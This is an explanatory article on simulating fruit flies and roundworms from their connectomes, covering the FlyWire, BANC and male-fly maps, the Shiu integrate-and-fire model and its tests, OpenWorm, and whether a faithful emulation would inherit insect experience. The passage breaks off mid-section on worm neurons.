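# Simulated flies and worms built from connectomes, and whether they would inherit insect experience

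## What are these simulations, and what do they have to do with consciousness?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Neurons are cells that carry signals, mostly as changes in voltage, and synapses are the junctions where one neuron acts on another, usually by releasing a chemical. Biologists have made connectomes of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and programmers now run these maps as software, sometimes with a simulated or robotic body attached. Some scientists think that insects have experiences. If both lines of work are on the right track, they raise the question of whether a program that copied a fly's nervous system faithfully enough would have whatever experience the fly has.

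*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and lives for roughly two weeks. The adult hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons, often rounded to 300, but it can learn. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, describes how the worm becomes more attracted to smells it has encountered with food and avoids temperatures it has encountered with harm.

The fruit fly is much harder to simulate than the worm. Its brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, and its ventral nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings and roughly corresponds to a spinal cord, has about 20,000 more. About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back. A map of the brain alone therefore leaves out the neurons that connect to the leg and wing muscles.

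To make a connectome, researchers preserve the nervous system of a dead animal, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) describes the result as a large table of numbers, in which each entry counts the synapses from one neuron to another. The table leaves out the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. To run a connectome as a simulation, researchers have to get those values from somewhere else or guess them.

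### From the first worm map to simulated flies

- 1986: White, Southgate and colleagues (1986), in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, published the worm's connectome. It was the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal, as Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, points out. The team tried to trace the neurons with a computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory, gave up, and did it by hand with coloured pens on printed micrographs. The project took 15 years. The map combines pieces of several different worms and contains about 5,000 chemical synapses.
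- 2011: Volunteers and scientists launched OpenWorm, an open project to simulate the whole worm.
- 2018: Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, argued that "virtual insects" were achievable within 25 to 50 years.
- 2024: Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. They put the total number of synapses in that brain at around 130 million, so even this map assigns fewer than half of them to a known pair of neurons.
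- 2025 to 2026: Two maps joined the brain to the nerve cord. The map of a male fly first appeared in October 2025 in the preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), with 166,691 neurons, and Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published the final version in September 2026. The map of a female fly came out in Nature in 2026, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. It took 155 proofreaders about three and a half years, and it still identifies the cells on both sides of only 18% of its synapses.
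- 2026: Simulated flies began to run in a closed loop, an arrangement in which the body's movements change what the simulated senses receive, which in turn changes the next movement. The company Eon Systems showed one, which the software vendor MindStudio presented as whole-brain emulation. Hobbyists followed in September, once the male connectome was out. The machine in boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) has a webcam for eyes and a small walking robot for legs, and the robot's motion sensors feed the simulated fly's sense of balance.

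Mineault went through the September demonstrations that had public source code and found that most of them did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a fly plays Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Its author said that the system had learned only one track, could not play others and made little use of what the fly "saw".

### Simulation and emulation

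To ask whether a simulated fly or worm would have experiences, we need to distinguish simulation from emulation, though people often use the words interchangeably. A simulation is any running model of a system, however rough. An emulation is a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the functions of the original's parts, so that the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of the parts.

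The distinction goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop. They also gave it a mathematical form, with a narrower sense of "simulation" in which the outputs have to match. Suppose that a brain has a state $x(t)$ at time $t$, that a rule $f$ takes this state and the current input $I$ to the next state, and that a rule $g$ turns the state into output:

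$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model has its own state $X$, update rule $F$ and output rule $G$. The model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, $F$ equals $f$ up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The model then passes through counterparts of the brain's states in the same order, and its outputs cannot match the brain's merely because of how someone chose $G$.

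No model of a real brain is likely to meet the strict definition. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error grows until the model no longer matches the animal. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulated fly would then have to do something the original might have done, but not exactly what it did.

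Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, an animator could write a program that moves six legs just as a fly does, even though nothing inside the program corresponds to a neuron.

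Disturbance is a good way to expose that sort of imitation. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes that a model worm should react to a poke or a flash of light as a real worm would, and should go on behaving like a worm without piling up errors. (The article calls a model that passes a "simulation", so the vocabulary is not uniform even among people who care about the difference.)

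Zanichelli and colleagues set five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation" on the companion website to their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. It must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, include a variety of cell types, use at least point neurons (model neurons that treat the whole cell as a single point with one voltage) and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. This is a deliberately low bar. A model can meet it and still predict the animal badly, because the survey treats faithfulness as a separate quantity that must be measured.

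### Experience, sentience and intelligence

None of these definitions includes experience. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "mind emulation" for a copy that produces subjective mental states of the same kind as the original brain. They include it for completeness, near the top of their ranked success criteria, but don't examine it because of the conceptual difficulties. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave consciousness out of their survey. An engineer could therefore meet every technical criterion in this literature without knowing whether the result felt anything.

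An animal has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that animal, a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard. When a fly's foot touches sugar, receptors fire and the fly extends its mouthparts to drink. The question is whether the sugar tastes of anything to the fly. It could do so even if the fly doesn't reflect on the taste or have any idea of itself as a fly. "Consciousness" often means subjective experience, but it can also mean wakefulness or self-awareness, so the narrower phrase is less ambiguous.

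Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, though some authors use the word for experience of any kind. An animal that saw light and dark but never liked or minded anything would have subjective experience without sentience. It is hard to say whether any such animal exists. The distinction matters mostly for ethics, since a creature that can suffer has a more obvious claim to moral concern than one that only sees. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) expect whole-brain emulations to raise questions of moral status.

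Intelligence is the ability to do things like learn, solve problems and adjust to new circumstances. Collins says honeybees can count, remember things for months and tell other bees where food is by dancing. Observers can establish all of this by watching what bees do. Whether a bee feels anything while it counts is a separate question. Clever behaviour may turn out to be evidence of experience, but that connection needs an argument.

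### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case for experience in a simulated insect comes down to a short argument:

1. Insects have some form of subjective experience.
2. That experience depends on the organisation of the nervous system at some grain, that is, at some level of detail from whole brain systems down to molecules.
3. A given simulation reproduces that organisation at that grain.
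4. Therefore, the simulation has that experience.

For the argument to work, "depends" in premise 2 has to mean that the organisation of the nervous system is enough for the experience, so that anything with the same organisation has the same experience, whatever its material. Nearly everyone would agree with the weaker claim that damage to a fly's nervous system would change its experience, if it has any. But that experience might also depend on something besides the organisation, such as the chemistry of living cells. The best-known reason to believe the stronger claim is computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for experience, whatever performs them.

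Denying premise 1 means holding that flies have no experience at all. On this view, a fly detects sugar, learns which smells go with it and walks towards it without experiencing anything. The premise has to be stated separately for the worm, which is a nematode and not an insect. Someone could reasonably grant experience to flies and bees but deny it to an animal with 302 neurons.

A person who denies premise 2 may be certain that flies feel things but reject the idea that software could. On this view, a perfect model of a fly's brain would not feel anything, just as a perfect model of a storm would not get anyone wet. *Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophy paper, describes the underlying dispute as one about the difference between simulating a brain and duplicating its causal powers. David Chalmers claimed that if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with digital chips, the person's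 experience would stay the same, but Mazviita Chirimuuta disputes this.

Denying premise 3 means finding something that matters in the animal and is missing from the program. One of many candidates is neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues note that current models still largely omit it. Collins thought that integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, were "almost certainly" too simple for biological realism, and the boat.horse fly consists of neurons of this type. Mineault says that "virtual fly brains are not conscious", mostly for technical reasons, such as the missing sensory loop or a trained network on top of the connectome that produces most of the behaviour. These are good reasons to doubt that the September demonstrations copied a fly, but they might not apply to a better simulation,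 and they don't settle whether flies feel anything or whether software could.

Premises 2 and 3 are also hard to satisfy together. As a copy becomes more detailed, it becomes easier to believe that it would preserve experience, but harder to make the copy. Sandberg and Bostrom think a simulation that tracks every particle in a brain would plausibly be enough, even if experience involves quantum effects, provided that physical facts fix mental ones. Nobody can build such a simulation. A program that contains only the wiring and one standard model neuron will run on a home computer, but premise 2 then holds only if a fly's experience requires nothing more. The argument works only if both premises are true at the same level of detail.

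Without premise 1, premises 2 and 3, suitably restated, still imply that the simulation has whatever experience the insect has, including none. An entomologist who regards flies as automata can accept this and expect a perfect emulation to be an automaton too, while someone who is sure that bees suffer can reject it. Evidence about what flies feel is therefore separate from evidence about what software can copy, and strong evidence on one question doesn't make up for weak evidence on the other. Suppose someone gives premises 1 and 2 a probability of one half each, gives premise 3 a probability of one in 100 for a particular program, and treats the three as independent. The probability that all three are true is then one in 400. The probability that the program has experiences is at least that high, because it might have them for some reason unrelated to its likeness to a fly.

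By the same conditional, anyone who is certain that no program could feel anything, and accepts that some program copies a fly in every respect that matters to experience, must conclude that the fly feels nothing either.

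## How does a fly's wiring diagram become a running model?

A connectome can't run as a model until someone adds rules for how its neurons behave. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, added about as few rules as possible. Every neuron in their model of a fly's brain is the same simple unit, every synapse has the same strength, and they tuned only one number themselves. The model has no body, and its only sensory input comes from the sensory neurons the experimenter switches on. Eon Systems later built on this model for its simulated fly.

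### The maps

This model uses FlyWire, a connectome of the brain of one seven-day-old female fly. An earlier team had cut the brain into slices about 40 nanometres thick, photographed them at 4 nanometres per pixel and released the images in 2018. Dorkenwald and colleagues traced the neurons with a neural network that finds the boundaries between cells. It sometimes split one neuron into pieces or merged two neighbours. Proofreaders spent about 33 person-years correcting these errors. They included members of fly laboratories, paid teams and players of Eyewire, an online game in which people trace neurons.

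When the team put 826 finished neurons through another round of checking, the original versions scored 99.2% by volume against the rechecked ones. But the proofreaders had concentrated on the thick "backbone" of each neuron, and most of the sites where a neuron receives signals are on its thin twigs. The team could attach 93.7% of the sending sites to a proofread cell, but only 44.7% of the receiving sites. Raising the share of receiving sites to 50% would mean checking more than 700,000 further fragments. Because neurons usually connect through several synapses, the team still found nearly all connections of ten or more synapses, though the synapse counts in the table are too low.

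Human experts can find synapses in micrographs of a fly's brain but can't reliably see which neurotransmitter each one releases. This chemical largely determines whether the synapse excites the next neuron (pushes it towards firing) or inhibits it. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to identify the neurotransmitter from the images. They took cell types whose transmitter other researchers had established by molecular methods, found those cells in the micrographs, and trained the network on image cubes 640 nanometres on a side, each centred on a synapse. On neurons outside the training set, the network chose the correct transmitter out of six for 87% of synapses. Taking the majority answer across each neuron's synapses raised the accuracy to 94%.

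The neurotransmitter classifier was much worse at detecting serotonin and identified only a third of the known serotonin cell types in FlyWire. It also labelled Kenyon cells as dopamine neurons, although they release acetylcholine. Kenyon cells are the main neurons of the mushroom body, where flies link smells to reward and punishment.

FlyWire stops at the neck, but the two later maps continue into the nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes the female one, BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), which has 155,916 neurons. The team collected 7,010 slices and spent about 38.6 person-years on proofreading. They worked out which muscles and organs many of the neurons serve, from the legs and wings to the gut and the uterus. They then estimated how strongly each neuron influences every other, using the wiring alone, without recordings from a living fly. By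 this estimate, the motor neurons of a body part depend mostly on the sensory neurons of that same part, and longer loops through the brain link the parts together.

Seven microscopes ran for 13 months to produce the images for the male map, MaleCNS, at a resolution of 8 nanometres in every direction. Proofreading took 44 person-years. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 40.1% of the map's synaptic connections have a proofread neuron at both ends, more than twice BANC's share of identified pairs. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work, reports 11,710 cell types. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain exist only in males or differ visibly between the sexes, and 12% are wired differently.

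### From table to equations

Shiu and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of FlyWire than the final one, with 127,400 neurons. Most of the neurons still missing were light receptors, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. Each neuron in the model is an integrate-and-fire neuron of the "leaky" kind, which means that it loses charge over time. Two equations describe neuron $i$:

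$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T_{\text{mbr}}}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's voltage and $g_i$ is the input now acting on it, in millivolts. By the first equation, the voltage drifts towards its resting value plus whatever input is present. By the second, the input fades away. When some other neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps after a short delay by the weight of the connection:

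$$w_{ji} = s_j \, n_{ji} \, W_{\text{syn}}$$

The number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is $n_{ji}$. The sign $s_j$ is $+1$ if neuron $j$ is excitatory and $-1$ if it is inhibitory, and $W_{\text{syn}}$ is one constant for the entire brain.

| Constant | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $V_{\text{rest}}$ | resting voltage, also the voltage after a spike | −52 mV |
| $V_{\text{threshold}}$ | voltage at which the neuron fires | −45 mV |
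| $T_{\text{mbr}}$ | response time of the membrane (10 kΩ cm² × 2 µF/cm²) | 20 ms |
| $\tau$ | time over which input fades | 5 ms |
| $T_{\text{refractory}}$ | pause after a spike | 2.2 ms |
| $T_{\text{dly}}$ | delay from a spike to its effect | 1.8 ms |
| $W_{\text{syn}}$ | input from one synapse | 0.275 mV |

Shiu and colleagues took every value except $W_{\text{syn}}$ from earlier recordings and models. They chose $W_{\text{syn}}$ so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron of the mouthparts, to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. The strength of the model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in.

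The model uses the predicted transmitters to set signs, treating a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites seem to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. Mistaking the Kenyon cells' acetylcholine for dopamine is therefore harmless here, since both count as excitatory. Treating the two transmitters alike is a more serious problem, because dopamine often changes how a circuit responds instead of simply exciting the next cell. The rule for glutamate is also a simplification, because glutamate can excite some fly neurons and inhibit others.

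### How many synapses does it take to fire a neuron?

Suppose that $N$ excitatory synapses onto a resting neuron become active at the same moment. The input jumps to $g_0 = 0.275N$ millivolts, and the voltage has to climb 7 millivolts, from −52 to −45. It is tempting to divide 7 by 0.275 and answer 26. But the input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds while the membrane responds with one of 20, so most of the input has gone before the voltage can catch up with it. Solving the two equations gives the rise above rest after $t$ milliseconds:

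$$u(t) = \frac{\tau}{T_{\text{mbr}} - \tau}\, g_0 \left(e^{-t/T_{\text{mbr}}} - e^{-t/\tau}\right) = \frac{g_0}{3}\left(e^{-t/20} - e^{-t/5}\right)$$

The rise peaks at $t = \tfrac{20}{3}\ln 4 \approx 9.2$ milliseconds, where it equals $4^{-4/3} g_0$, or about $0.1575\,g_0$. A single synapse therefore raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts. Setting $0.1575 \times 0.275N$ equal to 7 gives $N = 161.6$, so the neuron needs input from 162 synapses at once to fire.

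Few pairs of neurons have that many synapses between them. Of the 2.7 million FlyWire connections with at least five synapses, Dorkenwald and colleagues found only 15,837 with more than 100. So in the model, one spike from one neuron will almost never make a resting partner fire. Neurons fire because many inputs arrive together or because the same input fires repeatedly. If the inputs fire 100 times a second, for example, the average of $g$ is $0.275N \times 100 \times 0.005 = 0.1375N$ millivolts, and 51 synapses are enough to bring the average voltage to threshold.

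The constant 0.275 doesn't carry over to every map. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, reran the model on FlyWire and got almost the same response to sugar, with MN9 firing at 66.5 spikes a second compared with 67.0 in the original. With the same constant, BANC's response was about half as large. For MaleCNS, Muñoz Arias had to lower the constant to 0.18 to keep activity from spreading too widely, which raises the number of synapses in the example from 162 to 247. The MaleCNS table contains 124 million synapses and the BANC table 41.8 million, though the two have similar numbers of neurons. Much of that gap probably comes from how many synapses each team detected and attached, so $W_{\text{syn}}$ reflects both the fly's biology and a correction for how the map was made.

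### Sugar, water and a touch on the antenna

None of the model's neurons fires spontaneously, so the model brain is inactive until it receives input. Shiu and colleagues tested it by making chosen sensory neurons fire at random moments at a set average rate. They ran each experiment 30 times, simulating one second each time.

They began with feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the jointed mouthpart through which it drinks, and MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 simulations with the weights shuffled among the connections. So tuning $W_{\text{syn}}$ can't by itself account for the response. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger the movement. All ten responded in the model, and eight of them could drive MN9. Living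 flies need five of the ten to respond to sugar, and the model met the study's criterion for three of those.

The harder test is to predict something nobody has yet looked at. Ir94e neurons, a group of taste neurons named after their receptor, respond to low salt and had been linked to attraction. In the model they suppressed MN9, except when the sugar signal was strong. The researchers then bred flies in which light switches these neurons on, a technique known as optogenetics. As the model predicted, fewer flies extended the proboscis to a weak sugar solution when the light was on, but a strong solution still triggered the response.

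The model also predicted responses to water well. More than half of the neurons that responded to water in the model also responded to sugar. The researchers silenced six neurons that the model predicted were necessary for the response to water, and the response fell in five cases. They also silenced five neurons that responded to water in the model but were predicted to be unnecessary, and four of them did prove unnecessary. The model also predicted that sugar neurons help flies drink water, and silencing those neurons in flies confirmed this.

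The researchers tested the model on the grooming circuit, which they had not used to set $W_{\text{syn}}$. Flies wipe their antennae when certain touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae fire. The researchers activated 147 of these neurons in the model and searched for neurons that could drive either of two descending neurons known to trigger grooming. They found members of every cell type already known to be critical to the circuit, and few others.

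The model also made a finer prediction about two groups of touch neurons that both connect directly to aBN1, a single neuron on each side of the brain that promotes grooming. One group has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the other has 78, so from the counts alone one would expect both to excite it. In the model, only the first group excited it strongly. Researchers confirmed this in living flies with calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when a neuron is active. They traced the difference in the model to three inhibitory neurons between the second group and aBN1, but had not yet tested that explanation in flies.

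Some of the model's failures may reflect what it leaves out. Activating a cell type named Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but does nothing in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory and seems to work by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which releases the feeding circuit. Every neuron in the model starts out silent, so there is no inhibition to remove. The model also missed the role of a cell type named Usnea in feeding. Blocking an enzyme that Usnea would need to make neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) had the same effect on behaviour as silencing the cell. Usnea may therefore act through a kind of signal that the model doesn't contain.

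Changing $W_{\text{syn}}$ by 30% in either direction, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, lowered accuracy by only a few points. The assumption that glutamate is inhibitory mattered more. Making it excitatory stopped bitter tastes and Ir94e neurons from suppressing feeding, and raised false alarms in one of the main experiments from 1% to 16%.

### The "95% accuracy" in the press

The model is now better known for a 95% accuracy figure that its paper never gave as its overall accuracy. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* quotes Eon's announcement that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Torre News' *Scientists complete first-ever 'virtual brain upload'* repeated the figure, and Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI* credited it to the connectome without mentioning the model.

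What Shiu and colleagues report is that 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Without the largest experiment, the figure drops to 84%. In that experiment they took 106 cell types from the feeding region of the brain, activated each with light in ten flies, and recorded whether the flies lifted the first segment of the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would produce the movement, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and 4 of those did. That makes 101 correct answers out of 106, or 95.3%, which is probably where the press figure comes from. (The number 95% also appears in the robustness checks, but there it means that 95% of predictions stayed the same after a change to the model.)

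Only 14 of the 106 cell types produced the movement, so answering "no" every time would have been right 87% of the time. The model's positive predictions are better evidence for it, because 10 of the 11 were right, compared with about 13% for random guesses, and they identified 10 of the 14 types. This is a good result for a model with one tuned number, but the test only covered whether flies fixed to a glass slide made one movement of the mouthparts. It did not measure the model's accuracy for walking, flying or choosing where to go.

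### Training the missing values

A computer can also search for values of the neurons' unknown properties that make the circuit useful. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the part of the optic lobe that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, in 721 repeating columns that correspond to the facets of the eye. The researchers pieced the wiring together from local reconstructions and assumed that it repeats exactly across the visual field.

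Many neurons in this part of the brain don't fire spikes, so the model uses smoothly varying voltages. For neuron $i$ of type $a$, receiving input from neurons $j$ of various types $b$:

$$\tau_a \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_a^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j s_{ab}\,\alpha_{ab}\,n_{ji}\,\max(0, V_j) + e_i$$

The synapse counts $n_{ji}$ and the signs $s_{ab}$ are fixed, and $e_i$ is the light falling on a receptor. Training sets a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength per synapse, $\alpha_{ab}$, for each pair of connected types. This gives the model 734 free values, compared with one in Shiu's model. Without a connectome, it would have well over a million.

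The researchers showed the network film clips and adjusted the 734 values by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, until a small second network could work out from the first one's activity how things in the picture were moving. The second network received only one instant of activity at a time, so it relied on the simulated neurons to detect motion. The training used no recordings from a fly's brain. The researchers trained 50 versions from different starting points and compared the best ten with 26 published studies of real neurons.

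Fly vision separates neurons that respond to brightening from those that respond to dimming, and the ten models together predicted the right preference for all 32 cell types in which anyone had measured it. They also identified T4 and T5, the best-known motion detectors in the fly's eye. Good predictions required both the detailed wiring and the training. A network with the real wiring but random parameter values still sorted brightening from dimming but was poor at predicting the direction of motion. A trained network with only a coarse table of which cell types connect to which made poor predictions in general.

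Even so, wiring and task together did not determine how the circuit works. One subtype of T4 responds to upward motion in real flies. The 50 trained networks fell into three groups: this neuron preferred upward motion in the first (average task error 5.297), preferred downward motion in the second (5.316) and had no preference in the third (5.357). The correct group had the lowest error, but by less than half a percent over the group with the direction reversed, so a network can perform the task about as well with an individual neuron's preference backwards.

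Recordings from other cells in the visual system are a reason for similar caution. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the neurobiologists Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier describe cell types that share some of their connections but respond differently to the same images. Clandinin thinks connectome-based models provide a sketch of what a brain area does, and compares them to a pointillist painting, where it is a mistake to read too much into a single dot.

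### What a connectome leaves out

Synaptic strength is the most obvious gap, since synapse counts are only a proxy for it. Dorkenwald and colleagues mention that an inhibitory synapse in a fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, whereas the two are equally strong in Shiu's model. A transmitter's effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors, which the micrographs don't show.

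No single set of weights is right for all flies. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares FlyWire with an earlier partial map and finds that weights vary surprisingly between animals, and even within one animal. Connections of more than ten synapses, however, are highly conserved. A model of a typical fly can therefore tolerate some error in its weights, though a copy of one particular fly could tolerate less.

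A connectome doesn't record which ion channels a neuron has. These pores let charge through the neuron's membrane, and they affect how fast it responds and whether it fires spikes at all. Shiu's model gives all 127,400 neurons the same membrane and ignores their shapes. The images do show shape, which can matter a great deal. Lappalainen and colleagues had to split CT1, a giant neuron that spans the whole optic lobe, into separate units for each column because its parts work almost independently.

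The fly maps lack electrical synapses, in which current passes directly from one neuron to another, because the images are too coarse to show them. The worm's connectome includes them. The neuroscientist Eve Marder points out in The Transmitter that some cells have both electrical and chemical connections, so a map of only the chemical ones can miss many parallel pathways.

Neuromodulators may be a bigger problem. Eckstein and colleagues count about 53 neuropeptides and peptide hormones in the fly, and some of these act on cells that share no synapse with the neuron that released them. Hunger, for instance, changes how strongly sugar-sensing neurons respond. A starved fly and a full one could have identical connectomes and still respond differently to the same drop of sugar. Nothing in Shiu's equations distinguishes the two flies.

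Glia, the cells that surround and support neurons, also influence neural activity. About 13% of the cell bodies in the FlyWire images belong to glia or other non-neuronal cells, but proofreaders have corrected only a few of them, and neither model contains any.

A connectome also records a single moment in one animal's life, while real synapses change with experience. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, calls this change "what makes a brain a brain" and finds it odd to leave it out of a model. Lappalainen's network changes during training, but by a procedure that no fly uses, and its weights then stay fixed. Shiu's model has no rule for changing weights, so pairing a smell with sugar, however many times, would not change how the simulated brain responds to the smell.

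## Why has the worm, with 302 neurons, not been fully emulated?

Nobody has built a program that reproduces the range of a worm's behavior, let alone one that also passes through the same neural states. This is despite the fact that White and colleagues published the worm's wiring, including its electrical synapses, in 1986, and a cheap laptop can easily run 302 model neurons. Some of the delay is due to a lack of money and unfilled jobs. The rest is due to how worm neurons work, much of which researchers discovered only after the first attempts at emulation had begun.

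### OpenWorm

Several teams tried before OpenWorm did. OpenWorm's history of the field begins with NemaSys, a University of Oregon project, planned in about 1997, to model every neuron, synapse and sense. It produced four papers on pieces of the model. A Tokyo project of about 1998 published an initial report and nothing more. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University had a simulated worm that backed away when poked on the head. The team didn't know how strong the worm's connections were, so they used a machine-learning algorithm to find values that produced the right reaction. The model's success is therefore weak evidence of what the worm's real connections are like.

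OpenWorm began with a tweet on 1 January 2010, in which the software engineer Giovanni Idili proposed, as a new year's resolution, to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, then a doctoral student in San Diego, liked the idea, and in early 2011 they started the project with the engineer Matteo Cantarelli and Timothy Busbice. Within weeks they were working with Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin, two researchers in Russia who had already simulated a worm's muscles and neurons. They aimed to build a complete virtual worm, with a body as well as a brain.

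OpenWorm has relied heavily on volunteers and small amounts of funding. A Kickstarter campaign raised $121,000 in 2014, Google sponsored a few summer students, and Amazon donated computing credits. More recently, the project has offered small stipends to junior researchers and advertised a research post at University College London.

Two programs form the model's core. The first, c302, generates a network of model neurons from a connectome at a chosen level of detail. The second, Sibernetic, represents the body and the surrounding liquid as about 100,000 particles that push and pull on one another, which makes the simulated worm soft. The neurons activate 95 muscles, and the simulated calcium in each muscle sets its force.

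According to a roadmap that OpenWorm (2026) published in February, all 302 neurons in the current model are identical. Each has four types of ion channel, with properties taken from recordings of muscle, and every synapse has the same baseline strength. Signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the model worm can't react to a touch.

The standard run simulates 15 milliseconds. According to the roadmap, the simulation already matches a real worm's speed, body curvature and wave frequency to within 15%. But a swimming worm takes around half a second to complete one wave, so a 15-millisecond run is too short to establish a frequency. The claim may rest on longer runs, since the project has also released a movie of five simulated seconds. However, the same roadmap lists the software for automatically checking the worm's movement as "broken".

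OpenWorm planned to divide the neurons into 128 classes by September 2026, add touch and neuropeptides by December, and add the pharynx, intestine and egg-laying system by June 2027. It set no date for the full set of 959 cells. The roadmap lists five pieces of infrastructure to build before any of this, such as a working test system and a shared data store. OpenWorm estimates that they will take 133 hours in total, a little over three weeks for one full-time programmer. The roadmap lists no leader for any of them, so at least this part of the delay is unrelated to neuroscience.

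### The Lego robot

In 2014 Busbice used the worm's connectome to control a Lego Mindstorms robot, which some press coverage treated as an uploaded worm. Each neuron was a small program that added up incoming signals, weighted by the number of synapses, and sent out a signal when the total crossed a threshold. If nothing arrived for 200 milliseconds, the total went back to zero. When a sonar sensor detected an object within 20 centimetres, the software activated the neurons that respond to touch on a worm's nose. Other inputs activated the neurons that respond to food and to touch at the front and rear of the body. The software set the left motor's speed by adding up the signals to the muscles on the worm's left side, and did the same on the right.

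The robot stopped near obstacles, moved forwards or backwards when its touch sensors were triggered, and drove forwards when the food neurons were active. Real worms do similar things, but a two-wheeled robot can do little except move forwards or backwards, turn and stop, so it will often resemble a worm by chance.

The steering also came from Busbice's rule for the wheels, not the worm. A worm crawls on its side and bends towards its back or belly, so a difference between its left and right muscles does little to steer it. To credit the wiring with the robot's behaviour, one would at least have to show that the same robot fails when the connections are scrambled. That control matters because researchers have since used a worm's connectome to make a simulated fly body walk.

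### Neurons without spikes

Busbice's simulated neurons either fired or did not. Most real worm neurons have no firing threshold. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the amount of transmitter they release changes with it. *C. elegans* has no genes for the voltage-gated sodium channels that produce spikes in most other animals. According to *Synaptic Vesicle Endocytosis in Different Model Systems*, these graded voltages trigger transmitter release at the junctions between the worm's nerves and muscles.

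Some worm neurons fire spikes, though biologists long believed that none did. The first one found was AWA, which detects smells. In *C. elegans enteric motor neurons fire synchronized action potentials* (2022), Jiang, Su and colleagues recorded from AVL and DVB, two motor neurons that help the worm empty its gut about every 45 seconds. When the researchers injected a little current, both cells produced full spikes, carried by calcium. These lasted nearly 400 milliseconds at half their height, more than 100 times as long as the pause after a spike in Shiu's fly model. In AVL, a second spike followed in the opposite direction. RIS, which sits close to AVL and uses the same transmitter, did not spike at any current the researchers tried.

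Graded signalling makes the values missing from a connectome more important. In a spiking neuron, the threshold removes small errors, since an input that falls slightly short has the same effect on the next cell as no input. In a graded neuron, a small error in voltage slightly changes the output, which passes the error to the next neuron. Modelling such a cell requires knowing its own channels and membrane properties, which are usually measured by patch clamping, where someone places an electrode on each neuron by hand. Asterisk puts the practical limit at about three neurons at once. OpenWorm expects to calibrate its 128 neuron classes from about 20 neurons with suitable recordings.

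### Computation inside a single neuron

Even with the right channels, a model that gives each neuron one voltage would miss differences in activity within a neuron that the worm seems to use to steer. As the worm crawls, its head sweeps from side to side, so a smell that is stronger on one side rises and falls with each sweep. To turn towards the smell, the worm has to combine what it smells with where its head is. Two neurons named RIA, one on each side of the body, seem to do this, each within its own axon (the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals).

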